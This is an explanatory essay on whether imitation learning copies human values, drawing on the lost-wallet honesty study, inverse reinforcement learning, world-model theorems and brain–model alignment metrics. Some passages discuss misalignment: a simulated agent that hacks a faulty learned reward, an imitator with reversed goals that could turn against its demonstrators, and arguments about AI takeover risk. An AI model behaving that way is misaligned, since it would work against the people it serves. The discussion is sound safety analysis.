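# Does imitation learning reproduce the internal structure behind human values?

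## What imitation copies and what human values are made of

Imitation learning means training a model to give the outputs that a demonstrator gave in the same situation. Engineers have used it for decades to teach cars to steer and helicopters to fly, mostly because showing a machine what to do is often easier than writing a rule that scores how well it did. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained this way too. The demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text, and the output to match is the next word. A smaller group of systems learns from records of people's choices, such as which of two gambles they took.

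What people write and choose depends on what they want and care about. A model that predicts their writing and choices very well may therefore have learned some of the mechanisms behind wanting and caring, and so have goals and values organised like a person's. It may also have learned only the outputs. Telling these apart requires knowing what imitation training measures and what there is inside a person for it to copy.

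A lost wallet makes a good test case because economists have studied it on a large scale. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had research assistants hand in 17,303 wallets at banks, hotels, museums, post offices and police stations in 40 countries, saying they had found them in the street. The standard wallet was a transparent card case holding a key, a grocery list, the owner's business cards and either no money or the local equivalent of $13.45. Employees emailed the owner about 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the team also tried $94.15. Reporting rates there were 46% with no money, 61% with the small sum and 72% with the large one.

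### The imitation loss

Suppose a model has to predict what these employees did. Write $s$ for the situation (what was in the wallet, where, and so on), $a$ for what the person did, and $p(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the model gave to that action beforehand. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is the average of $-\log p$ over all $N$ recorded cases:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(a_i \mid s_i)$$

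People reported 72% of the $94 wallets. A model that assigns a report a probability of 0.72 has a loss of 0.33 on each reported wallet and 1.27 on each unreported one, for an average of 0.59. A model that assigns 0.55 averages 0.65. The average loss is lowest at 0.72, so training pulls the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the data.

Predicting text uses the same loss. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) treat the prompt plus everything written so far as the situation and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole passage, so the setup can express any distribution over texts. The demonstrator, however, is now the writer, and the person with the wallet is someone the writer describes. The loss counts a crime novel in which the clerk pockets the cash in the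 same way as a news report about an honest clerk.

The formula doesn't include the demonstrator's internal states. Foster and colleagues call the training data "reward-free" because the learner sees situations and actions but never the reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action and so describes what the demonstrator was after. They also don't assume that the demonstrator was good at getting it. In their experiments, they used rewards to train an expert (reinforcement learning) on a simulated walking robot and on an Atari game, then gave an imitator only the expert's situations and actions. The gap between the imitator's performance and the expert's did not grow as the tasks got longer.

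Their main theorem explains why this can work without any knowledge of the reward:

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\widehat{\pi}) \le \widetilde{O}\left(\sqrt{\sigma^2 D^2} + R\,D^2\right)$$

On the left is the expert's expected score minus the imitator's. On the right, $D^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the two systems' distributions over entire runs of behaviour. $R$ caps the total reward, $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's own randomness moves its expected score, and the $\widetilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms. One can plug in any fixed reward function with a bounded total. An imitator that behaves like the expert will score like the expert by every such standard, and so the proof never has to establish which standard the expert was pursuing. (Whether anyone could work that out from behaviour is a separate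 problem.)

The inequality holds for any imitator, but it guarantees a close score only when $D^2$ is small. More demonstrations can drive $D^2$ toward zero only if some setting of the model reproduces the demonstrator exactly, and nobody should expect that for human beings. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) covers the case where no setting does. The guaranteed bound is then the error of the best available approximation times a factor that grows with the length of the sequence, and no algorithm based on next-token prediction can avoid at least linear growth in the worst case. So one has to check even whether the outputs match, especially over long sequences.

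Imitation might still copy something internal. Two models that give the same probabilities everywhere have the same loss, so the data provide no basis for choosing between them. But a network has to compute its probabilities somehow, and modelling what motivates people may be the most efficient way to do it. Whether it is depends on the network's architecture, the training procedure and the range of situations in the data, none of which the loss formula specifies.

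### What there is in a person to copy

People return lost wallets more often when the wallets contain more money. Cohn and colleagues found evidence against some mundane explanations for this. Onlookers, security cameras and differences in state law explained little of the pattern, so fear of punishment looks like an unlikely cause. People did not expect a bigger reward for returning more money. They also didn't return the wallet and keep the cash, since more than 98% of the money came back in the wallets the team collected.

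The researchers settled on a model with four components: the payoff from keeping the wallet, the effort of contacting the owner, concern for the owner, and reluctance to see oneself as a thief. They separated the last two by putting a key in some wallets, since a key is valuable to its owner but worthless to anyone else. People reported wallets with a key 9.2 percentage points more often than otherwise identical wallets without one, which seems to reflect concern for the owner. In surveys, people said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held, while the key made no reliable difference to this feeling. The researchers acknowledge that survey answers are weaker evidence than behaviour. Still, "honesty" here seems to include at least two motives, concern for the owner and reluctance to feel like a thief, which respond to different features of the wallet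 and together outweigh the desire to keep the money.

The mechanisms usually proposed to underlie these motives are innate drives and the reward signals they generate, learned estimates of how much reward will follow from a state or an action, concepts such as fairness or theft, planning, and feedback from other people. Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed one of the more detailed versions, which an essay in the magazine Asterisk presents alongside the neuroscience. In his account, the brain has two parts. A "steering subsystem", chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and issues the signals for hunger, fear, play, social contact and so on. A "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts out nearly useless, builds up a model of the world, generates plans and predicts how well they will turn out.

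Evolution cannot have wired the concept of a wallet or a thief into the hypothalamus, so this division leaves open how the thought of pocketing a stranger's money comes to feel bad. Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Each circuit takes in activity from many learned concepts and keeps the connections that improve its predictions. One estimates how rewarding a thought is overall, and others predict goosebumps, flight or tears. Once a circuit is trained, an abstract idea can trigger an innate reaction.

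Some of this rests on solid ground. The responses of certain dopamine neurons closely track reward-prediction errors, the gap between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how close a sung note comes to the remembered song of a tutor, so there the brain computes a reward from something it has learned. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which feed different compartments of their learning centre. A 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types sits in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which is where Byrnes would expect evolution to have put its custom wiring. (It shows that these regions are complicated. It doesn't show what the complication is for.)

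The essay in Asterisk calls the theory as a whole "far from validated in its details". Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the cortex's organisation comes from experience and how much from inheritance. They also disagree about whether the brain puts options on a single scale of value or runs many evaluations side by side, though the fly evidence at least suggests the second. Most of the circuit-level evidence concerns mating, loneliness and song in mice, birds and insects, so applying it to a clerk's sense of fairness takes a good deal of extrapolation.

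The dispute over what is innate and what is learned extends to social feedback. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) note that cultures differ widely in what their members find rewarding, and argue that children learn much of this from praise, smiles and correction. They propose that a child builds an internal model of the caregiver's rewards and keeps using it when the caregiver is absent. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes puts more weight on inborn social drives, including a drive for other people's approval. The two accounts overlap, because Rong and Kleiman-Weiner assume from the outset that the learner cares about social reward, and that concern has to be inborn.

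### The Schwartz value circle

Comparing a model with a person at the level of the hypothalamus is not practical, so researchers who want to compare values usually turn to psychology, and in particular to Schwartz's theory. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz describes values as beliefs about desirable goals. These beliefs carry feeling, apply across situations, and serve as standards for judging actions and people, and people differ in how they rank them by importance. The theory has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism.

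The values form a circle in that order, with universalism next to self-direction. Adjacent values are compatible, while values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. One axis runs from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and the other runs from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism). For example, returning a stranger's wallet falls on the self-transcendence side, and keeping the money falls on the self-enhancement side.

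If values form a circle, people's ratings of how important each value is to them should correlate most strongly for neighbouring values, and the correlation should fall with distance around the circle, reaching its lowest point for values 180 degrees apart. Schwartz and Cieciuch, in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, gave 53,472 people a questionnaire for a newer version of the theory with 19 values. It measured 15 of them reliably in the vast majority of groups, which supports the questionnaire more than the circle. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, ran a harder test. They pooled 318 correlation matrices covering 251,239 people, sorted them into eight clusters with similar patterns and fitted a mathematical circle to each. Three of the eight fitted well and matched the theory. They also note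 that multidimensional scaling, the technique most researchers use to draw the map of values, has a bias toward producing circles.

Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, asked people about the meanings of value words rather than about their motivations. In one of the seven studies, 109 psychology students rated the similarity of 16 values in pairs, for 120 comparisons. In others, participants sorted the words into piles or arranged them in space. Across 1,086 participants in the UK and Brazil, the resulting maps looked broadly like Schwartz's, so questions about vocabulary can produce something like his circle. Similarity in meaning doesn't fully match how people prioritize values, since an earlier study cited in the paper found only a modest association (r = −0.26) between how similar two values seemed in meaning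 and how far apart people rated them in importance. But if a language model's answers form a circle, the first explanation to consider is that it has learned what "power" and "benevolence" mean.

### Four claims about the same model

"The model has learned human values" can mean at least four things. Here is what each would mean for a model that correctly predicts that the wallet will be returned.

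1. The model matches human outputs. Given a description of the wallet, it puts the chance of an email at about 46%, 61% or 72% depending on the cash, and it does comparably well on other things people do.
2. The model represents human values as facts about people. It has an internal representation, a pattern of activity that stands for something and is available to later processing, of (say) the clerk's dislike of feeling like a thief, and it uses this to reach its prediction.
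3. The model organises these representations as people do. Concern for the owner and dislike of stealing are separate inside it, the cash bears on both and the key only on the first, and both pull against the wish for money.
4. These representations govern the model's own choices. Suppose the model runs a shop's inbox and notices that a customer has overpaid by $94. The internal states that served to predict the clerk's honesty now tip the model toward sending the money back.

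Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the next. A big enough table of past cases would match outputs on those cases without containing anything we would call a value. A con artist may understand other people's consciences in detail, including how they are structured, and use that knowledge to rob those people.

People can also have values without an accurate theory of them. Cohn and colleagues asked 299 members of the public to forecast the American results, with a cash bonus for accuracy. On average, they predicted that reporting rates would fall from 73% with no money to 65% with the small sum and 55% with the large one, when in fact the rates rose. Top academic economists did somewhat better, predicting 69%, 69% and 66%, but they also failed to expect the rise. Presumably many of these forecasters would have returned the wallet themselves, for the ordinary reasons. An imitator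 could easily have an accurate theory of these values without holding them.

The relevant evidence for the claim about choices would be an evaluative representation, an internal state that encodes how favourable something is to the agent, as opposed to what the thing is like. The kind of model also matters for this claim. A base model (a language model that has read its training text and had no further training) continues whatever text it receives. If the text is about a thief, the continuation will have the thief keep the wallet, so it is hard to say what the model's own choice would be. The question is clearer after post-training, when developers turn a base model into an assistant that answers requests and acts on them.

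### Why the difference matters

Suppose two models are fitted only to wallets that contained a key. One learns a curve in which more cash means more emails. The other estimates the owner's loss and the clerk's self-image separately and adds them. Both give the same probabilities for $0, $13.45 and $94.15, so they have the same training loss, and more data of this kind can't distinguish them. When the key is removed, the curve predicts no change, while the other model predicts the drop that was actually observed, provided it has learned somewhere what a key is worth to its owner.

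Adding keyless wallets to the training data would correct the curve. A language model's training text covers so many situations that it may leave far less room for this sort of look-alike than a toy example with three data points does, though how much less is an empirical question. A model that acts also creates unfamiliar situations itself. Foster and colleagues describe how a small early departure from the demonstrator can lead an imitator into circumstances where it imitates less accurately.

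Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built a small simulation of two agents that differ internally but behave alike until their caregiver leaves. Each agent moves about a five-by-five grid, with a small penalty for each step forward, and the caregiver rewards it for reaching a green square. One agent learns only from the caregiver's rewards. The other also trains an internal model of those rewards, which replaces them when the caregiver is absent but has no effect on the agent's behavior while the caregiver is present. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver leaves, and both agents continue learning. The first soon stops reaching the square altogether, while the one with the internal model keeps reaching it as well as before.

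The internal model must be accurate, though. When the researchers trained it on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward kept rising after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the green square less and less often. It had found a looping path that scored highly under its faulty copy of the caregiver's rewards.

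## Can goals be inferred from behaviour?

In that simulation, the researchers could see that the copy was faulty because they had written the caregiver's rewards themselves. A real person's goals aren't written down, so an observer has to infer them from what the person does. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the mathematical version of this problem. The observer knows the environment: the states a person can be in, the available actions, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. The observer also knows the person's policy, or what the person does in every state. The task is to find the reward function that produced this policy.

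Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition as follows. The policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here $R$ lists the reward for each state, $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action $a$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the total future reward from each state. So the condition holds when the person can't gain by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. Many reward functions meet this condition, including one that is zero everywhere, because every action then gives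 the same total reward.

### Watching in more than one environment

More observation removes some of this ambiguity. Suppose a woman walks home through a park every day. She may like the trees, or the park may just be on the shortest route. If the city opens a street that gives her a shorter route, her next few walks will show which explanation is right. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity experimental and proved that an observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a small number of them to remove it.

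They call the remaining ambiguity representational. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change anyone's behaviour in any environment. No experiment can rule out a reward of zero everywhere either, because someone who is indifferent to everything might happen to take exactly the woman's walks. Neither problem is very troubling, but the proof also assumes that she always acts optimally for her own goals, which people don't always do.

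### Cake or salad

Suppose a man chooses cake over salad every day in a canteen. The obvious explanation is that he wants cake and knows how to get it, but he might instead want salad and reliably pick whatever he wants least, or want neither and take the cake from habit. All three explanations predict his lunches equally well, even though the second sounds silly. If the canteen added a plate with two slices of cake, they could predict different choices.

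| Reading | Reward for salad, cake, two slices | Old menu | New menu | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cake, plans well | 0, 1, 2 | Cake | Two slices | Two slices |
| Wants salad, plans perversely | 0, −1, −2 | Cake | Two slices | Salad |
| Acts from habit | 0, 0, 0 | Cake | Cake | Anything |

The new plate separates habit from the other two readings, unless the habit is to take the plate with the most cake. It doesn't separate those two from each other, and neither would a plate of gravel. A man who picks what he wants least would take the gravel if he disliked it, but if he leaves it, an observer can say that he wants gravel and avoids it for that reason. If we reverse the sign of every reward and also reverse the planning, the two readings predict the same choice from every possible menu and disagree only about what would be good for him.

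### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) states this in general form. It describes a person as a planner $p$ applied to a reward function $R$. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and habits, and outputs the policy $\pi$, so $p(R) = \pi$. The paper assumes that the observer already knows $\pi$ perfectly in every state, so further observation can't help.

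Behaviour alone rules out no reward function, because any $R$ can be paired with a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. This is a serious problem for a machine that has to act on the person's behalf. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever the machine does, under some reward function it falls short of the best achievable result by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

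When too many explanations fit the behaviour, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward together. They argue in four steps that this remedy fails.

1. Any pair that fits will produce the policy if one runs the planner on the reward. So the shortest program for the policy can't be much longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits.
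2. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into a pair that nobody would accept. One such pair has a planner that always follows the policy and a reward of zero. Another has a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does. The third is this last pair with both parts negated.
3. These three pairs are therefore within a few lines of the shortest program for any pair that fits.
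4. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. So if the correct pair is $(p, R)$, the pair with the opposite reward costs only a couple of minus signs more.

More data can't break these near-ties, because every pair already fits all the data. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the correct pair is a single character.

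The argument so far shows that bad pairs are about as simple as any. The further claim, that the correct pair is a good deal more complex, is a conjecture. The evidence for it is that a sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail about which choices are mistakes and how large they are, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one. This evidence is inconclusive. Human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program that produces it might use something like a planner and a reward, because brains may work that way. The correct pair would then be about as short as the bad ones. The fourth step would still apply, so the explanation that a man wants cake would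 be almost exactly as simple as the explanation that he perversely avoids salad.

People still infer each other's goals from behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they can because they share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Asking people what they want doesn't remove the need for these assumptions, since saying "I love cake" is also an action, and a perverse enough planner could say it while hating cake. A language model has read a huge number of sentences in which people apply these assumptions to each other, so it can presumably learn to predict how they would usually judge someone's goals. It can do so without treating those judgements as correct.

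### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers who use IRL pick a planner in advance. The simplest choice is to assume that the person acts optimally. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes but makes costly ones rarer:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^\star(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^\star(s,a')}}$$

$Q^\star(s,a)$ is the expected future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent chooses the better action. Noise in the agent's choices helps us infer how strong a preference is. If the man takes cake on 73% of days, cake must be worth about $1/\beta$ more to him than salad. If he took it every day, we could infer only that he prefers it.

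*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out what remains ambiguous under each assumption. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, the reward IRL finds ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward, provided the environment stays the same. The same is true of a third standard model, in which people give up some reward to keep their choices random. If the person is optimal, IRL recovers the best policies but usually not the ranking of the rest.

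A change of environment removes these guarantees. Suppose a walker takes a riverside path that floods on half of all days, when staying at home is worth 0. Perhaps the walk is worth 1 in any weather. Perhaps it is worth 10 when dry and −8 when flooded, which also averages 1. If the path starts flooding on 90% of days, the first average stays at 1 and the second drops to −6.2. The two numbers could just as well have been a million and minus 999,998, in which case even a tiny change in the odds of flooding would matter. This is why Skalse and Abate find no guarantee for an environment that differs only slightly from the one where the observer watched. (Watching the walker through a wet month would help, but then someone has to arrange for the wet month.)

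The same thing happens if the observer is wrong about the environment or about how the person weighs the future. Some patterns of reward cancel out exactly at one discount factor, so they don't affect behaviour however large they are, but they no longer cancel at a slightly different discount factor. An arbitrarily small mistake about the discount factor or the transition probabilities can therefore lead the observer to infer a reward function nearly unrelated to the true one. The Boltzmann model is robust to a wrong value of $\beta$, but the optimality model isn't robust to any error.

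These are worst cases, and typical errors may be much smaller. Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a wrong model of the person can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Some error is still certain, because all three standard models assume a constant discount factor, while a large behavioural literature suggests that people discount the near future more steeply than the far future.

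### Beliefs are easier to recover than goals

The mathematical results are more encouraging for beliefs about the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that receive a goal as an instruction and act on it. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. The paper proves that if an agent is competent at enough goals with many steps, an outsider can work out how its environment behaves from its choices alone.

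To see how, suppose a vending machine gives out cake with an unknown probability $P$ at each press. Give the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways: flip the left switch and then get at most $k$ cakes from 100 presses, or flip the right switch and then get more than $k$. A competent agent flips the switch for the likelier outcome. Raise $k$ from zero until the agent changes sides, and $k/100$ is an estimate of $P$. Repeating this for every action in every state gives a full model of the environment, which Richens and colleagues call a world model. The error in each estimated probability $\hat{P}$ is at most

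$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence that the agent can handle, and $\delta$ is its failure rate, meaning that it succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. For $P = 0.5$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate is within 0.075. Agents that handle only goals about the very next step are a different matter: one can be optimal at all of these while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

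The proof assumes that the agent doesn't randomise and that its environment is finite and fully observable, with fixed rules and no dead ends. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the proof's assumption about competence. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error.

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent sees only in part and to agents that randomise, as long as a randomising agent's failure rate is below one half. The limit is one half because an agent that flips a coin between the two switches already achieves at least half of the best possible success rate without knowing anything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World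 Models in Pieces*, point out that real agents are good at some things and bad at others. They prove that, for any failure rate below 100%, every suboptimal agent of the type they study exceeds that rate on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test one transition at a time, and get an error of order $1/n + \delta$ for each transition where the agent passes.

None of this reveals what an agent wants, because the experimenter supplies the goal. IRL infers the goal from behaviour and a model of the environment, whereas Richens and colleagues infer the model from behaviour and the goal. They also assume that the agent is competent, which rules out the perverse planner. And an agent that will pursue any goal it receives needn't have a fixed set of values. A satnav, for example, has to represent the roads correctly to guide drivers to different destinations, but it has no destination of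 its own.

Other people are part of the environment too, so an agent that can carry out long plans involving shop clerks would need to encode how clerks respond to finding money. This is knowledge of human values as facts about people. The theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to share those values. The theorem also shows only that someone could extract a world model from the policy, not that the agent has an internal representation and uses it to plan.

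### Would a good imitator learn to plan?

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that a good enough imitator would probably reproduce the internal structure behind human values. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model biased toward simple solutions should learn something close to the planning process by imitating those decisions. It probably won't learn the process exactly, however, and a planner with slightly wrong goals might be dangerous.

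The first step is more convincing for some decisions than for others. A look-ahead procedure is a far more compact way to predict a strong chess player's moves in unrecorded positions than a list of moves, but the rule "takes cake" is enough to predict the man in the canteen. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a program can always produce the same behaviour without planning, so a preference for simplicity favours a planner only where planning is the shorter way to produce it. Human text contains plenty of both kinds of decision. The world-model theorem gives the first step some support, since an agent competent at long goals must at least encode the facts a planner would need. Richens and colleagues also cite studies that found signs of planning in systems not built to plan, which suggests that training can produce a planner.

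For the second step, Krueger gives the example of a person who plans over a limited period and an imitator that learns to plan the same way but without the limit. If the training data contain only choices whose effects arrive within a month, a one-month planner and an unlimited one could make the same choices, and the unlimited one may be simpler to write down. But human data aren't so narrow. People retire, spend their savings and stop working at five o'clock, and an imitator that planned without limits would predict all of this badly. The error is most likely to remain where there are few data, for instance in choices about amounts of power that no demonstrator has had.

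Krueger is quite uncertain about how much the problem matters, and notes that small errors may be harmless, that the imitator may lack the context that informed the human's decision, and that developers could choose models that are unable to plan. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, are more dismissive of the danger. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would then accept human extinction. A system that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person, and training strongly penalises terrible imitations. This seems right for situations that resemble the training data. For unfamiliar ones, the argument depends on an advanced imitator continuing to imitate well, which is much of what is in dispute. Both sides are reasoning from first principles, without experiments.

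### What an imitator can ignore

An imitator can copy the man in the canteen without deciding whether he wants cake. All the explanations that fit his behaviour make the same predictions, so the imitator can copy his planner and reward as a single unit. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that even an algorithm that searches for a reward can perform almost as well as the expert without finding the expert's true reward.

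The ambiguity returns if developers train the imitator to do better than its demonstrators. They then have to decide which of the demonstrators' choices were mistakes, and behaviour doesn't settle whether the cake was one. How the imitator works internally could also matter. An imitator that had learned the perverse version, with a reversed reward and a planner that reverses it back, would still imitate perfectly. If later training repaired the planner but left the reward alone, the imitator would start working against the people it had copied. There is no particular reason to expect this exact failure, but matching the demonstrators' choices would not rule it out.

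Armstrong and Mindermann's proof covers only behaviour, and looking inside the system can provide further evidence. A planner that reverses its reward and one that doesn't are different mechanisms, even if they always make the same choices. If the man's dopamine neurons respond to an unexpected slice of cake as they do to other rewards, that is evidence against his secretly wanting salad. This inference also assumes that the dopamine signal, rather than something else in his brain, should count as wanting.

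## How the similarity of two systems' internals is measured

The internals of two systems, unlike their behaviour, can't always be compared directly, because their parts may not correspond. A brain scan gives a signal from each of thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels, while one layer of a language model holds perhaps 1,600 numbers. No voxel has a counterpart among those numbers.

Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have all studied how similar two systems' internals are, often without reading each other's work. In *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) give these fields a common definition of representational alignment, which is the extent to which two systems' internal representations agree. Researchers measure it either by learning a mapping from one system's activity to the other's or by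 comparing how each system arranges the same set of items.

### Predicting brain activity from model activity

An encoding model is a translation of this kind. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, use the standard procedure for text:

1. Give the language model the sentences that people read in the scanner, and record one layer's activity for each sentence.
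2. For each voxel, use some of the sentences to find a weighted sum of the layer's numbers that predicts the voxel's response.
3. Use the same weights to predict the responses to the remaining sentences.
4. Correlate these predictions with the recordings and average over voxels and people. The result is the brain score.

One of their experiments had 384 sentences, and each layer of GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019, has 1,600 numbers. With more weights than sentences, some set of weights will fit the training sentences perfectly, noise included. Ridge regression discourages this by penalising large weights:

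$$\min_w \; \lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $X$ is the layer's activity for each sentence, $y$ is the voxel's responses, $w$ is the weights, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

The brain score ignores any difference that the weights can undo by amplifying a faint signal, dropping a strong one or mixing several together. It also measures only how well the model predicts the brain recording, not the reverse, so a model that contains everything in the recording and much more can still get a perfect score.

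Recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would correlate with them at less than 1. The noise ceiling is the best score that the recordings allow. To estimate it, researchers often split the recordings in half and correlate the halves. If that correlation is $r = 0.25$, the Spearman–Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$, gives a reliability of 0.40 for the full data. A perfect model would then correlate with the data at about $\sqrt{0.40} = 0.63$, so a model that reaches 0.50 is at 79% of the ceiling.

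Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, discuss a well-known result by Schrimpf and colleagues, in which GPT2-XL accounted for 100% of the "explainable" variance in one dataset. "Explainable" variance is what remains after allowing for noise, so 100% of it may be a small part of the whole signal. A high ceiling doesn't prove that the data are good, either. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, note that a consistent error will appear in both halves of the data and leave the ceiling unchanged.

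### Comparing distances: the four acts

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does without a translation. It takes the same items in both systems, computes the distance between every pair of items within each system, and correlates the two lists of distances, usually by rank:

$$\text{RSA}(X,Y) = \rho\big(d(x_i,x_j),\; d(y_i,y_j)\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<j$$

Take four acts: helping, keeping a promise, stealing and insulting. Suppose that a person and a model each store just two numbers for an act, one for how good it is and one for how far it consists of words. (All of these figures are invented, and real systems don't come with labelled numbers.)

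| Act | Person: goodness, words | Model: goodness, words |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 9, 1 | 30, 0 |
| Keep a promise | 8, 4 | 29, 10 |
| Steal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Insult | 2, 5 | 5, 5 |

The six distances, with their ranks in brackets, are:

| Pair | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Help, keep a promise | 3.2 (1) | 10.0 (2) |
| Steal, insult | 5.4 (2) | 7.1 (1) |
| Keep a promise, insult | 6.1 (3) | 24.5 (3) |
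| Help, insult | 8.1 (4) | 25.5 (4) |
| Keep a promise, steal | 8.9 (5) | 30.7 (6) |
| Help, steal | 9.1 (6) | 30.0 (5) |

Four ranks differ by one, so the squared differences add up to 4, and the rank correlation is $1 - 6 \times 4/(6 \times 35) = 0.89$. The model's larger units don't affect the score, and neither would spreading goodness and words across a thousand neurons, as long as the distances stayed the same. But with only six pairs, the score is still 0.89 if we swap the model's entries for helping and promise-keeping, which is one reason to use many more items in practice.

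Three models with the same stored numbers can choose differently among the four acts. The first picks the act with the highest goodness number, so it helps. The second picks the lowest, so it steals. The third picks the act with the most words, so it keeps its promise. All three score 0.89 against the person, because the calculation doesn't include the rule for choosing. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves more generally that RSA depends only on the representations, so it equals 1 for two tasks that share the same internal activity, even if their labels for it are entirely different.

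Recording closer to the choice helps only partly. Suppose researchers could record the final signal that each model maximises. For the four acts in order, the signal is 30, 29, 0, 5 in the helper and −30, −29, 0, −5 in the thief. The distances between acts are still identical in these two models, though they would differ in the third, whose signal is 0, 10, 0, 5. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour can't reveal whether someone's rewards and planning are both reversed. In this example, comparing distances can't detect a reversed value signal either.

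### Why the measures disagree

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares how items relate to each other, but it uses inner products. These are large when two items lie far from the average in the same direction. With one row per item and each column's mean subtracted, the linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

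where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. CKA ignores rotations and overall scale, but it does register the stretching of one direction relative to another.

The mutual nearest neighbours measure keeps much less. For each item $i$, it finds the $k$ closest items in each system, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and averages the share that the two lists have in common:

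$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

It ignores how far away the neighbours are and everything about the items beyond them.

Suppose the model stores goodness very faintly, so that every goodness number is a hundredth of its earlier size.

| Measure | Original model | Faint goodness |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.89 | −0.20 |
| CKA | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=1$ | 1.00 | 0.25 |

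A regression without a penalty would do equally well on both versions, since it can multiply goodness by 100. If later processing in the model can use the faint signal, the regression correctly shows that the information is available, but if later processing responds mainly to large differences, the distance measures describe the model better.

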